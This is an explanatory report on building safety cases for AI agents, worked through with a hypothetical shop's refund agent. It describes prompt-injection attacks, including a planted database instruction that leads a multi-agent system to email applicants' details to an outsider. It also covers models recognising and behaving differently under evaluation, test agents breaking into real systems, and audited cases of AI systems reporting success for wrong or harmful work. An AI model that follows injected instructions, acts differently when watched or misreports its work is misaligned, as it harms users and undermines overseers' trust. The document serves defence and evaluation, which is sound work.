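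Developers cannot test a model on a real power station, so they next choose *proxy tasks*. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves a break-in by finding a string of characters hidden in the target system. Their threshold is that the model must not raise the non-expert to the skill level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. Developers then measure the model's performance when it works alone, when an evaluator guides it, or when volunteers use it as an assistant.

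The template includes reasons why each step might fail. Developers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that their model happens to do badly. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, leaving gaps in the list of risk models. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the argument relies on monitoring after release and on procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. Taking a model offline does not work if anyone can download its weights. Goemans and colleagues also decided against a numerical limit on the overall risk, because they thought it would suggest more precision than current methods have. This kind of inability argument therefore does not produce a figure comparable to the shop's 1 in 100,000.

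### How inability arguments expire

An inability argument applies to one level of capability, and developers keep raising that level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then tested OpenAI's models on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

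Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median cost of $168 a run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used a different set of 226 hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

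A developer could have cited Zero Energy as evidence of inability for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same test was evidence against inability for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own assessments also changed between the two models. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical", and then announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Under exclusion, the inability argument fails if the developer cannot rule out the dangerous capability, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. OpenAI later released Astra with a Critical rating, so an argument for the safety of that release has to rest on safeguards or on how the model behaves.

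The results do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any company it targeted. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. Switching off the safeguards was appropriate because an inability argument is supposed to hold without them. The other two conditions made the test easier than a real attack. A model that fails such a test would probably fail a real attack too, but a model that passes defeats the inability argument without showing how dangerous it would be in practice.

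A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that fails 12 attempts in a row may still have a success rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence, and an attacker who can pay for repeated attempts needs only one success.

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for AI that helps human attackers, and in 2024 they called attacks by AI acting alone speculative. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra carried out such attacks in every completed run on AISI's hardest network. The shop also relies on a small inability claim if it assumes that its agent is not skilled enough to get round the payment tool. Upgrading the agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra might improve its results on every refund test and yet make that assumption false.

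### From the test to use

A capability score shows only the least a model can do, because the testers may not have brought out its full ability. Bringing out that ability is called *elicitation*. For the most dangerous attackers, Goemans and colleagues want developers to give the model tools and a scaffold, train it further on relevant examples, and revise the prompts until the gains level off. Testing at full strength is itself risky, and agents in several cyber tests in 2026 broke into real systems. Even this testing may not be enough, because a government could use a private database of software flaws to train the model further than the testers could. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model can improve somewhat after release without becoming dangerous.

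The refund tests have a similar weakness. Employees who play impostors for an afternoon are less inventive than people who make a living from refund fraud, so the agent may look better than it is.

Conditions may also change after a good test. If impostors become ten times as common, an agent that still lets through 1% of them goes from 10 events a year to 100. Repeating the original 300,000 tests would give the same result, because the agent has not changed.

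A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered questions such as whether the conversation looked like an evaluation. The best wording differs between models, so the researchers selected up to five questions for each one. They measured recognition by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. On an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

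Some of this measured ability may reflect the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, so a different mix of transcripts can change the ranking. They also asked the models directly, and a model that can tell tests from real use when asked may not do so while working, or may not act on it.

Models that recognise a test seldom say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal activity they could read. They used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in each model's activity that distinguishes "you are talking to a real user" from "you are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models, this direction separated honesty-test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a judge model found no sign of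 awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show awareness. The signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between the questions and the chats. Still, a tester cannot conclude that a model took a test for real work just because the transcript shows no sign of awareness.

A model that frequently remarks on being tested also poses a problem. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

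Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves in the rest as it would with real customers. Then only 60,000 of the shop's 300,000 clean tests count, and the upper limit rises from 10 events a year to 50. If the agent recognises 99% of the tests, the limit is 1,000 a year. An agent with no inclination to behave differently in tests would give accurate results even if it recognised them, but the shop can't assume its agent is like this, because that is what it is trying to find out.

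The best remedy is probably to make the test as much like real work as possible. The shop could have the agent handle live requests while employees approve each payment and message before it goes out. This makes customers wait longer, and the agent may notice that someone is checking. Testing on last year's records is faster, but the customers in those records were replying to an employee and cannot answer the agent's questions.

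### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The 3/n rule uses only whether an event occurred in each task. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each task. Because a language model's output varies, a given request has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if a single run turns out well. They call this probability the request's *elicitation probability*. A request with a probability of 1 in 10,000 looks the same as a harmless one in an ordinary test, but such near misses give a clue about what would happen with more requests.

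Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set, which belong to the worst requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the score of the worst request among n rises linearly with log n. The researchers fit this line to the ten points and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

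A simplified version with two points shows how this would work for the shop. Say that among 1,000 test requests, the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an event, and the tenth worst a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The tenth worst of 1,000 stands for the worst of 100. So as the number of requests grew tenfold, the exponent fell from 6 to 4, or by a third. On a straight line it keeps falling by a third with every further tenfold increase:

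| Number of requests | Chance of an event on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

Adding up the chances for all the requests along this curve gives a little over one event a year. The shop would have reached this estimate from 1,000 requests, while the 3/n rule would give only an upper limit of 3,000 events a year from the same number.

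Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 requests designed to obtain instructions for making it. Using 100 to 1,000 of these, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell-shaped curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and their method again did better than the simpler one.

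This method answers the complaint that tests cannot reveal rare failures, but it gives an estimate, whereas the 3/n rule gives a limit. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the chance of at least one failure from 1,000 requests were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. With an error of that size, the shop's one event a year could really be 25. The method also assumes that the straight line continues into a range that nobody has observed, and Butler and Finelli objected to reliability growth models for much the same reason.

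The number of runs required is another obstacle for agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues looked for one specific sentence, whose probability they could read directly from the model in a single pass. A refund agent can send money to a stranger through countless sequences of steps, so the shop would have to estimate the probability by running each request many times. To see an outcome with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance even once, it would need about a million runs of that request, more than the 300,000 tasks in the entire plain test. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning unpromising requests early and sampling more efficiently. Both would help, but they leave this to future work.

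Their forecasts also reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, which is just enough for the shop to forecast a year's traffic from 1,000 requests. They assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, which will not be true if impostors tell each other what works.

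## Building the agent so that unsafe actions are unavailable

Test results describe how a model behaved, and a model that recognises a test or meets a cleverer impostor may behave differently. A design-based argument leaves the model's behaviour out as far as possible. It has three premises:

1. The undesirable event requires a certain action or flow of information, such as a payment.
2. Software outside the model carries out every such action and refuses it in stated conditions.
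3. The model cannot change this software or get round it.

If all three premises are true, the event cannot happen, even if the model is confused, deceived or trying to cause it. Engineers can check the second premise by reading and testing perhaps a few hundred lines of ordinary code. That is much less work than running 300,000 test tasks, and they don't have to repeat it for each new model. The third premise is an inability claim, so they have to recheck it whenever the model changes.

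### Ways of limiting an agent

Under *least privilege*, an old principle of computer security, each component has only the permissions its job requires. The refund agent, for example, needs to read one customer's orders but not the whole customer database. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends giving a booking agent the same access as the user it serves, so that a malicious user cannot reach other people's calendars through it. Restricting what an agent can read is more reliable than telling it to keep records private, because it cannot disclose records it has never read.

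A *permission gate* blocks certain actions until a person or program approves them. In an example from *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han et al., 2026), a coding agent may read and edit files and run tests freely, but needs a person's approval to delete files or publish code. Gates work best for rare actions. If employees had to approve every refund, the agent would save them little time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions.

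*Isolation* means running the agent in a compartment from which it can reach only certain files, programs and network addresses. It does little to prevent misuse of the tools that remain inside. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads during tasks such as banking. The researchers put an agent based on GPT-4o mini in a compartment enforced by seL4, an operating-system kernel. The attacks needed only tools that the agent was supposed to have. With every tool still available, they succeeded in 48% of 249 cases, compared with 52% without the compartment.

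Spending limits reduce the size of a failure. If the shop allows only 20 payments a day to accounts other than the customer's original card, a trick that diverts payments to such accounts could work at most 40 times over a weekend, instead of perhaps 200. Making actions reversible gives people time to notice mistakes. If the payment tool holds each refund for 24 hours, an employee can cancel a wrong one before any money leaves, and no event has occurred under the shop's definition. This doesn't help with email, which can't be recalled once sent.

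### A token for every payment

Suppose the shop's identity service issues a token whenever a customer enters the right one-time code. The token is a short record that names the account and the conversation and expires after 30 minutes. The service signs it with a cryptographic key that the agent never holds. Customers type their codes into a form that goes straight to the service. The payment tool rejects any refund without a valid token for the account that placed the order. Even if a thief convinces the agent that he is the customer, the agent cannot create the token the refund requires.

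This removes one of the hazards in the shop's table. If the identity service is down and returns a blank result, the payment tool finds no token and does not pay. But the token only establishes who is asking, not where the money should go, so hidden text in a verified customer's receipt could still direct a refund to a thief's bank account. The email tool also doesn't require a token, so the agent can still send an order history to an address that someone changed an hour ago, or answer a friend's question in a forwarded thread.

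The shop closes the first gap by having customers enter any new bank account in the identity service's form. The service writes the bank account into the token, and the payment tool pays only that account or the original card. The shop closes the second gap by making the order lookup require a token too, and return only the records for the token's customer account. The email tool sends replies only to the verified address, and the scaffold deletes the records from the agent's memory when the token expires.

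With invented figures for an agent that would otherwise cause 40 events a year, the effect might be:

| Cause of the event | No token | Token for payments | Token also fixes the payee and unlocks order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to someone who has not passed the check | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment diverted by hidden text | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Personal data sent by email | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Identity service passes the wrong person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
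| Total | 40 | 20 | 2 |

The simple token halves the number of events but leaves the shop at twice its limit of 10. The full design meets the limit if the counts given as zero are correct. The two remaining events might happen because a thief gets the delivery agent to enter a new email address and a fault in the identity service makes the address look more than a week old. The payment tool would accept the resulting token because it is genuine. The shop therefore needs separate evidence about the identity service, such as tests and an incident record. Its separate limit for stolen phones still applies.

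The design also blocks some refunds that the shop owes. Say that 300,000 of the 1,000,000 requests a year are for refunds, and 3% of those customers cannot get a token because they have lost their phone, changed their email address this week or are writing for an elderly parent. Employees would have to handle these 9,000 refunds, and at ten minutes each that would take 1,500 hours a year, close to a full-time job. The shop would also have to extend its definition of the identity check, for example to include an employee looking at a passport. Otherwise, paying these customers would count as an event.

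Impostors without a token will also reach the employees. If all 1,000 of them persist, one in ten of the cases that employees handle will come from an impostor, compared with one in 1,000 of all requests. The employees are inside the system boundary, so their mistakes count as the system's. Two events already come from the identity service, so the employees can pay at most eight of those 1,000 impostors. The token has moved much of the risk from the model to the employees, so the safety argument has to cover their decisions too.

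### CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from data

The hidden text in the receipt is a *prompt injection*: an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The shop can guard its few tools individually, but a general assistant with dozens of tools needs a broader solution. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain and test it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* It works as follows:

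1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short Python program to do the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
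4. Before each tool call, it checks this information against security policies. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

For a refund, the program might be:

```
receipt = read_attachment()
amount = reader("Find the total on this receipt", receipt)
pay_refund(order, amount, original_card)
```

Hidden text in the receipt can make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but it cannot add a line to the program that emails the customer's address to a thief, because the planning model finished the program before the quarantined model read the receipt. This property, called *control-flow integrity*, means that only trusted information determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data may still determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes. Protecting the values themselves, such as the amount, requires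 policies that someone has to write.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, an assumption that Tallam and Miller (2025) criticise in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. This matters a great deal for the refund agent because its requests come from both customers and impostors. If an impostor asks for a refund to a new account, the planning model will write a program that pays the refund. To prevent this, the shop would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted data and base the program only on its own refund policy, and it would still need the identity token.

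Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together, running 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark is too easy to show much about the strongest models. Even if no attacks succeed in 949 tasks, that only shows that the success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, so any claim of a much lower rate has to rest on the system's design.

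Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller report that 67% of AgentDojo tasks were completed with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models without it, and four of them completed between 73% and 89% of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks, but this comparison is rough because the models differ. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.

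Some of CaMeL's measured security comes from agents that do very little. In tests with MiniMax-M2.7, *MetaPermit* (2026) counts 5,581 attacked runs that were secure but left the user's task undone. The agent made at most two tool calls in 4,706 of them. The model often failed to write a complete program, which suggests that CaMeL suits models that are good at programming.

The most useful comparison comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who ran the same models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. If a lookup reveals that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow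 branches already in its program.

### When secure agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator asks one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The orchestrator and the reading agent correctly treated this instruction as data. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the sending agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and emailed the details to the outsider.

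The researchers also proved that this weakness arises whenever agents call one another as tools, can combine those tools freely, and at least one tool returns untrusted data. Some user request will then let that data influence another agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains tool output. No attack succeeded against it. Because of this weakness, separate safety arguments for the shop's refund and delivery agents do not show that the two are safe together.

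All of this relies on the interpreter being correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses how such systems can mislabel data that untrusted input has influenced, and Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that this problem affects CaMeL. Suppose a program sets `approved` to "yes" only if an untrusted email contains a certain word. The interpreter may label "yes" as trusted because the value comes from the program, even though the email determined it. Garby and colleagues wrote an agent scaffold and proved its information-flow guarantee in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof makes the second premise of a design-based argument much stronger for their scaffold, but it does not fix the problem in CaMeL.

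### Simpler designs and what they give up

CaMeL is an example of one of the six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests that the developers did not foresee, and any reasoning about results |
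| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Changing the plan in response to the data, which can still alter what goes into each call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model instance reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Nuance, and tasks that do not split by document |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles values by name only, and a quarantined model without tools reads them | A planner that understands the content it is handling |
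| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program did not anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The scaffold deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that take account of what the user wrote |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation for a furniture shop's customer service agent, whose work includes handling returns. The refund agent could use the action selector. The model would sort each message into one of perhaps 15 types of request, and fixed code would do the rest. Hidden text could then cause a wrong classification but could not add a new action. However, the agent would lose much of the flexibility that led the shop to choose a language model, and a customer with two problems in one message might have to write twice.

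Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents based on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for specific applications, which don't need most of the abilities that these patterns remove.

### Checking code and workflows before they run

The second premise of a design-based argument concerns software, so engineers can sometimes prove it. Two systems attempt this for different objects.

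VeriGuard, by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), tries to prove properties of a *policy function*, a short program that decides whether to allow an action. A developer writes a rule in plain English, such as "pay refunds only to verified customers". A language model translates the rule into Python code and formal conditions, and generates tests and questions about any ambiguities. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that whenever the preconditions P hold before the code runs, the postconditions Q hold afterwards, written {P} code {Q}. In the refund example, Q might be that the function returns "allow" only if the customer entered a verification code in the last 30 minutes. If the proof fails, the language model uses the error to revise the code or the conditions.

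The proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But it shows only that the code matches the formal conditions, which a language model wrote. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. VeriGuard uses a different language, so its error rate may differ, but Miculicich and colleagues agree that a person has to check the conditions.

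A language model also fills in the function's inputs at run time by reading the agent's records. If an impostor's message causes the model to enter that the last check was five minutes ago, the verified function will correctly apply its rule to this false input and allow the payment. The shop should therefore take the time of the last check directly from the identity service's log.

On Agent Security Bench, attacks on four models succeeded between 50% and 64% of the time without a defence, and never with VeriGuard. The proof step probably contributed little to this result. A simpler guardrail, which asked a language model whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack, and VeriGuard's attack success rate had reached zero before the proof step. VeriGuard had a clearer advantage in task completion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under VeriGuard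 and 40.2% under the simpler guardrail. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 85.1% under VeriGuard, compared with 99.8% when nobody attacked it.

Agentproof, by Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), examines the *workflow graph*, a map of the steps an agent can take and the transitions between them. It extracts the graph automatically from four common agent frameworks, then searches for paths that break a rule. To check that a person reviews every payment, it deletes every human review step and looks for a remaining path from the start to the payment tool. If one exists, the agent can pay without review, and Agentproof displays the path. The shop could use the same method for its identity check.

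Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written. Five had structural faults, such as a step with no way out, and ten had no human review step. They included faults deliberately, so the counts do not measure how common faults are in practice. Agentproof also found a missing review step that randomly generated runs of the same workflow had not revealed. Its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

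If Agentproof finds no path that breaks a rule, no run that follows the graph can break it, but the graph has to match the real program. In one of the frameworks, Agentproof identifies human review steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it can misclassify steps with other names. The method is also of little use to the shop if the agent may call any tool at any time, because the graph then contains a path from the start straight to the payment tool. The shop would first have to reorganise the agent into fixed steps.

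### How these arguments fail

The simplest failure is a wrong setting, as in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The payment tool might have a test mode that skips the token check, and someone might forget to turn it off before launch. The written argument would be unchanged, and the code review would have found nothing wrong. The shop should therefore test the running system regularly by attempting payments without a token.

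The enforcing software may also have flaws, as CaMeL's interpreter does. A small tool with one job is easier to check than an interpreter for a programming language. Tallam and Miller also point to *side channels*, which leak information even when the program follows every rule. For example, if a program makes one harmless web request for each item in a secret list, the website's operator can learn the list's length by counting the requests.

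An agent's permissions tend to grow. Someone gives the refund agent a voucher tool to placate annoyed customers, then a tool to correct delivery addresses. Each addition seems reasonable but may let the agent bypass the payment tool. The shop can include its list of tools in the safety case, so that nobody can add one without revising the argument. This may be laborious in a large company. Tallam and Miller warn that hundreds of tools, each with its own policy, lead to duplicated and inconsistent rules.

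Permitted actions can also be harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even if an agent can only search for files and move them, a prompt injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In Lu and Bengio's gym case, the agent could call booking system operations that the normal user interface did not expose. The refund agent can have a valid token and still refuse a refund that the shop owes or pay one that breaks the refund policy.

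Design-based arguments also take time and money. Developers using CaMeL have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program without seeing any outputs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) extend CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They report that their system used 1.88 times as many tokens (units of text that the model processes) as an undefended agent. Adding checks by other models raised this to 6.57 times, and an attacker could still deceive the agent by altering pixels on the screen.

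### The case for putting safety in the scaffold

Ng and colleagues argue that safety should be a "runtime contract" that the scaffold enforces, rather than a property that developers try to train into the model. Under this contract, the scaffold must block dangerous actions and must not count a task as finished until there is machine-checkable evidence. The shop's agent, for example, could not mark a refund as paid until the payment tool's record confirmed it.

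They support their position with four audits. In the first, they reviewed 52 public incidents involving AI agents and language models between 2016 and January 2026. They judged that a working scaffold could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11, and they attributed only one mainly to the model's goals. In the second, they collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system reported success although its work was wrong, incomplete or harmful. In the third, they found that only 2 of 12 agent systems required checkable evidence before accepting work as finished. In the fourth, they estimated from the titles of 28,560 conference papers that 8 to 12 times as many papers address training models to be safe as address controls in use.

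The incident audit is the most relevant to a safety argument, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is nearly always possible to think of a control that would have stopped a known incident, but harder to choose that control beforehand without blocking too much legitimate work. Ng and colleagues' preventive controls also include input filters and monitors, which make mistakes of their own, so the 40 preventable incidents should not all be counted as cases where the harmful action could simply have been made unavailable. The count of paper titles shows where researchers focus, but not which approach works better.

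Lu and Bengio propose combining the two approaches by putting controls in the scaffold and using a separate model, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, to predict the consequences of actions. A scaffold alone may not be enough for the refund agent. Fixed code can check that a payment has a token and goes to the right account, but not whether the sofa arrived with a broken leg. A claim about how often the agent pays refunds that the shop does not owe therefore still needs evidence about the model's judgement.

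## Proving a bound on how often an undesirable event occurs

A proof about the payment tool covers only that tool. Whether the shop stays within its limit of 10 events a year also depends on how often customers fail to enter their codes, how often the model misreads a conversation and how long an impostor is willing to keep trying. A formal bound on how often the event occurs therefore requires a probabilistic description of the agent and its surroundings, and the bound holds for the shop only if that description is accurate.

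### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several research programmes of this kind under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Such a system has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a *specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then provides a proof or a bound to show that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can check only the system's outputs. For example, an instruction to pay £40 into a certain account is harmless or harmful depending on who owns the account, which the instruction doesn't include.

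The framework places no conditions on how developers made the AI system. Nobody needs to understand how the model works internally, as long as the verifier can establish that the model's outputs are safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, Level 0 means there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At Level 3, human experts have audited the whole model of causes and effects, and at Level 4 someone has proved that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model either, because the specification holds in every possible world. The payment tool comes close to Level 5 for one narrow property, because it refuses any payment that lacks a valid token, no matter what customers do.

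Specifications range from plain-English rules that a black-box AI interprets (Level 2) to a complete account of everything people might want in every context (Level 7). The shop's definition of an event, once written in logic, would be at Level 3, which covers limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.

The verifier's level determines what kind of guarantee the developer gets:

| Level | What the verifier does | What the developer learns |
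|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | Nothing quantitative |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which may be improvised, standardised or generated from templates | How the system did on those tests |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail | Whether the search found any |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever | An estimate that improves with computing time, by an unknown amount |
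| 8 | Also calculates how much a search of finite length has left uncovered | How much remains unchecked |
| 9 | Derives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | The true probability is no higher, if the world model is right |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | The same, and people can check the reasoning themselves |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. The shop's 300,000 clean test tasks yield a numerical bound, but they would be at Level 2 or 3 because the bound depends on real requests resembling the test tasks.

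### A chain for the refund agent

*Probabilistic model checking* is an established way of reaching Level 9. Engineers model the system as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and a program calculates the chance of ever reaching a bad state.

Suppose the shop's agent has no identity token and is worse than the agent that caused 40 events a year. Each task starts in the state "unverified". On each turn, the customer passes the identity check with probability 0.7, and nothing can go wrong after that. With probability 0.0001, the agent pays out wrongly. With probability 0.2999, the task stays unverified and the conversation continues.

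Let x be the chance that an unverified task ever ends in a wrong payment. Either this happens on the current turn, or the task stays unverified and faces the same chance again:

x = 0.0001 + 0.2999x, so x = 0.0001 / 0.7001.

This is about 1 in 7,000. With 1,000,000 tasks a year, the shop can expect 143 wrong payments, 14 times its limit.

A model checker solves equations like this for much larger chains. In PRISM, a language for describing them, the refund chain looks like this:

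```
dtmc
module refund
  // 0 = unverified, 1 = verified, 2 = paid out wrongly
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.2999:(s'=0) + 0.0001:(s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The shop's limit becomes the formula `P<=0.00001 [ F s=2 ]`, meaning the probability of eventually reaching state 2 is at most 1 in 100,000. For this chain, the checker would report that the formula is false. The shop can also solve the equation for the rate of wrong payouts, which shows that an agent meets the limit only if it pays out wrongly in no more than 7 of 1,000,000 turns.

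### A valid proof with a false conclusion

Suppose the shop improves the agent until its engineers believe that it pays out wrongly in 5 of 1,000,000 turns. The checker now confirms that the agent meets the limit, with about 7 events a year. But real impostors are better at fooling the agent than the employees who played them, so the true rate is three times as high.

| Agent | Wrong payments per 1,000,000 turns | Chance per task | Events a year |
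|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as modelled | 100 | 1 in 7,000 | 143 |
| Original, with the rate tripled | 300 | 1 in 2,300 | 428 |
| Improved, as modelled | 5 | 1 in 140,000 | 7 |
| Improved, with the rate tripled | 15 | 1 in 47,000 | 21 |

The proof correctly derives 7 events a year from an error rate of 5 in 1,000,000, and running the checker again will give the same result. But the shop has 21 events a year, twice its limit.

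The shop therefore needs evidence for the numbers in the chain, and for this chain, proving the bound does not reduce the testing it needs. To show with 95% confidence that the agent pays out wrongly in at most 7 of 1,000,000 turns, the shop needs about 430,000 turns without a wrong payout. At 1.43 turns per task, that is about 300,000 tasks, as many as it would need to test the limit directly.

A chain is more useful when an event requires several things to go wrong and the shop can measure each separately. Suppose the identity service's log shows that it returns a blank result in 1 of 1,000 tasks. The shop can force blank results in testing, and 3,000 tests in which the agent never treats one as a pass would limit its chance of doing so to 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two figures gives 1 in 1,000,000, or one event a year from this cause. Showing the same limit by testing ordinary tasks would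 take 3 million tests.

The structure of the chain can be wrong too. The refund chain represents everyone who writes in as the same average customer, who will probably pass the check soon, but an impostor never passes it. If nothing ends the conversation, an impostor who keeps writing will eventually succeed, however small the chance per turn. The shop needs to limit the number of turns, but the average chain doesn't show this. The chain also assumes that the twentieth turn is no more dangerous than the first, although by then the impostor has had nineteen chances to learn what the agent responds to.

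Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning a probability to each. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. For the refund agent, the set might contain every order in which an impostor could try ten known tricks. The verifier then doesn't need to guess how common each trick is, but the bound does not cover any trick outside those ten.

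They also give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For a ten-step refund task, an ε of 1 in 1,000,000 uses up the shop's whole limit. An ε of 1 in 10,000, which would be excellent for most models of human behaviour, allows up to 1,000 events a year.

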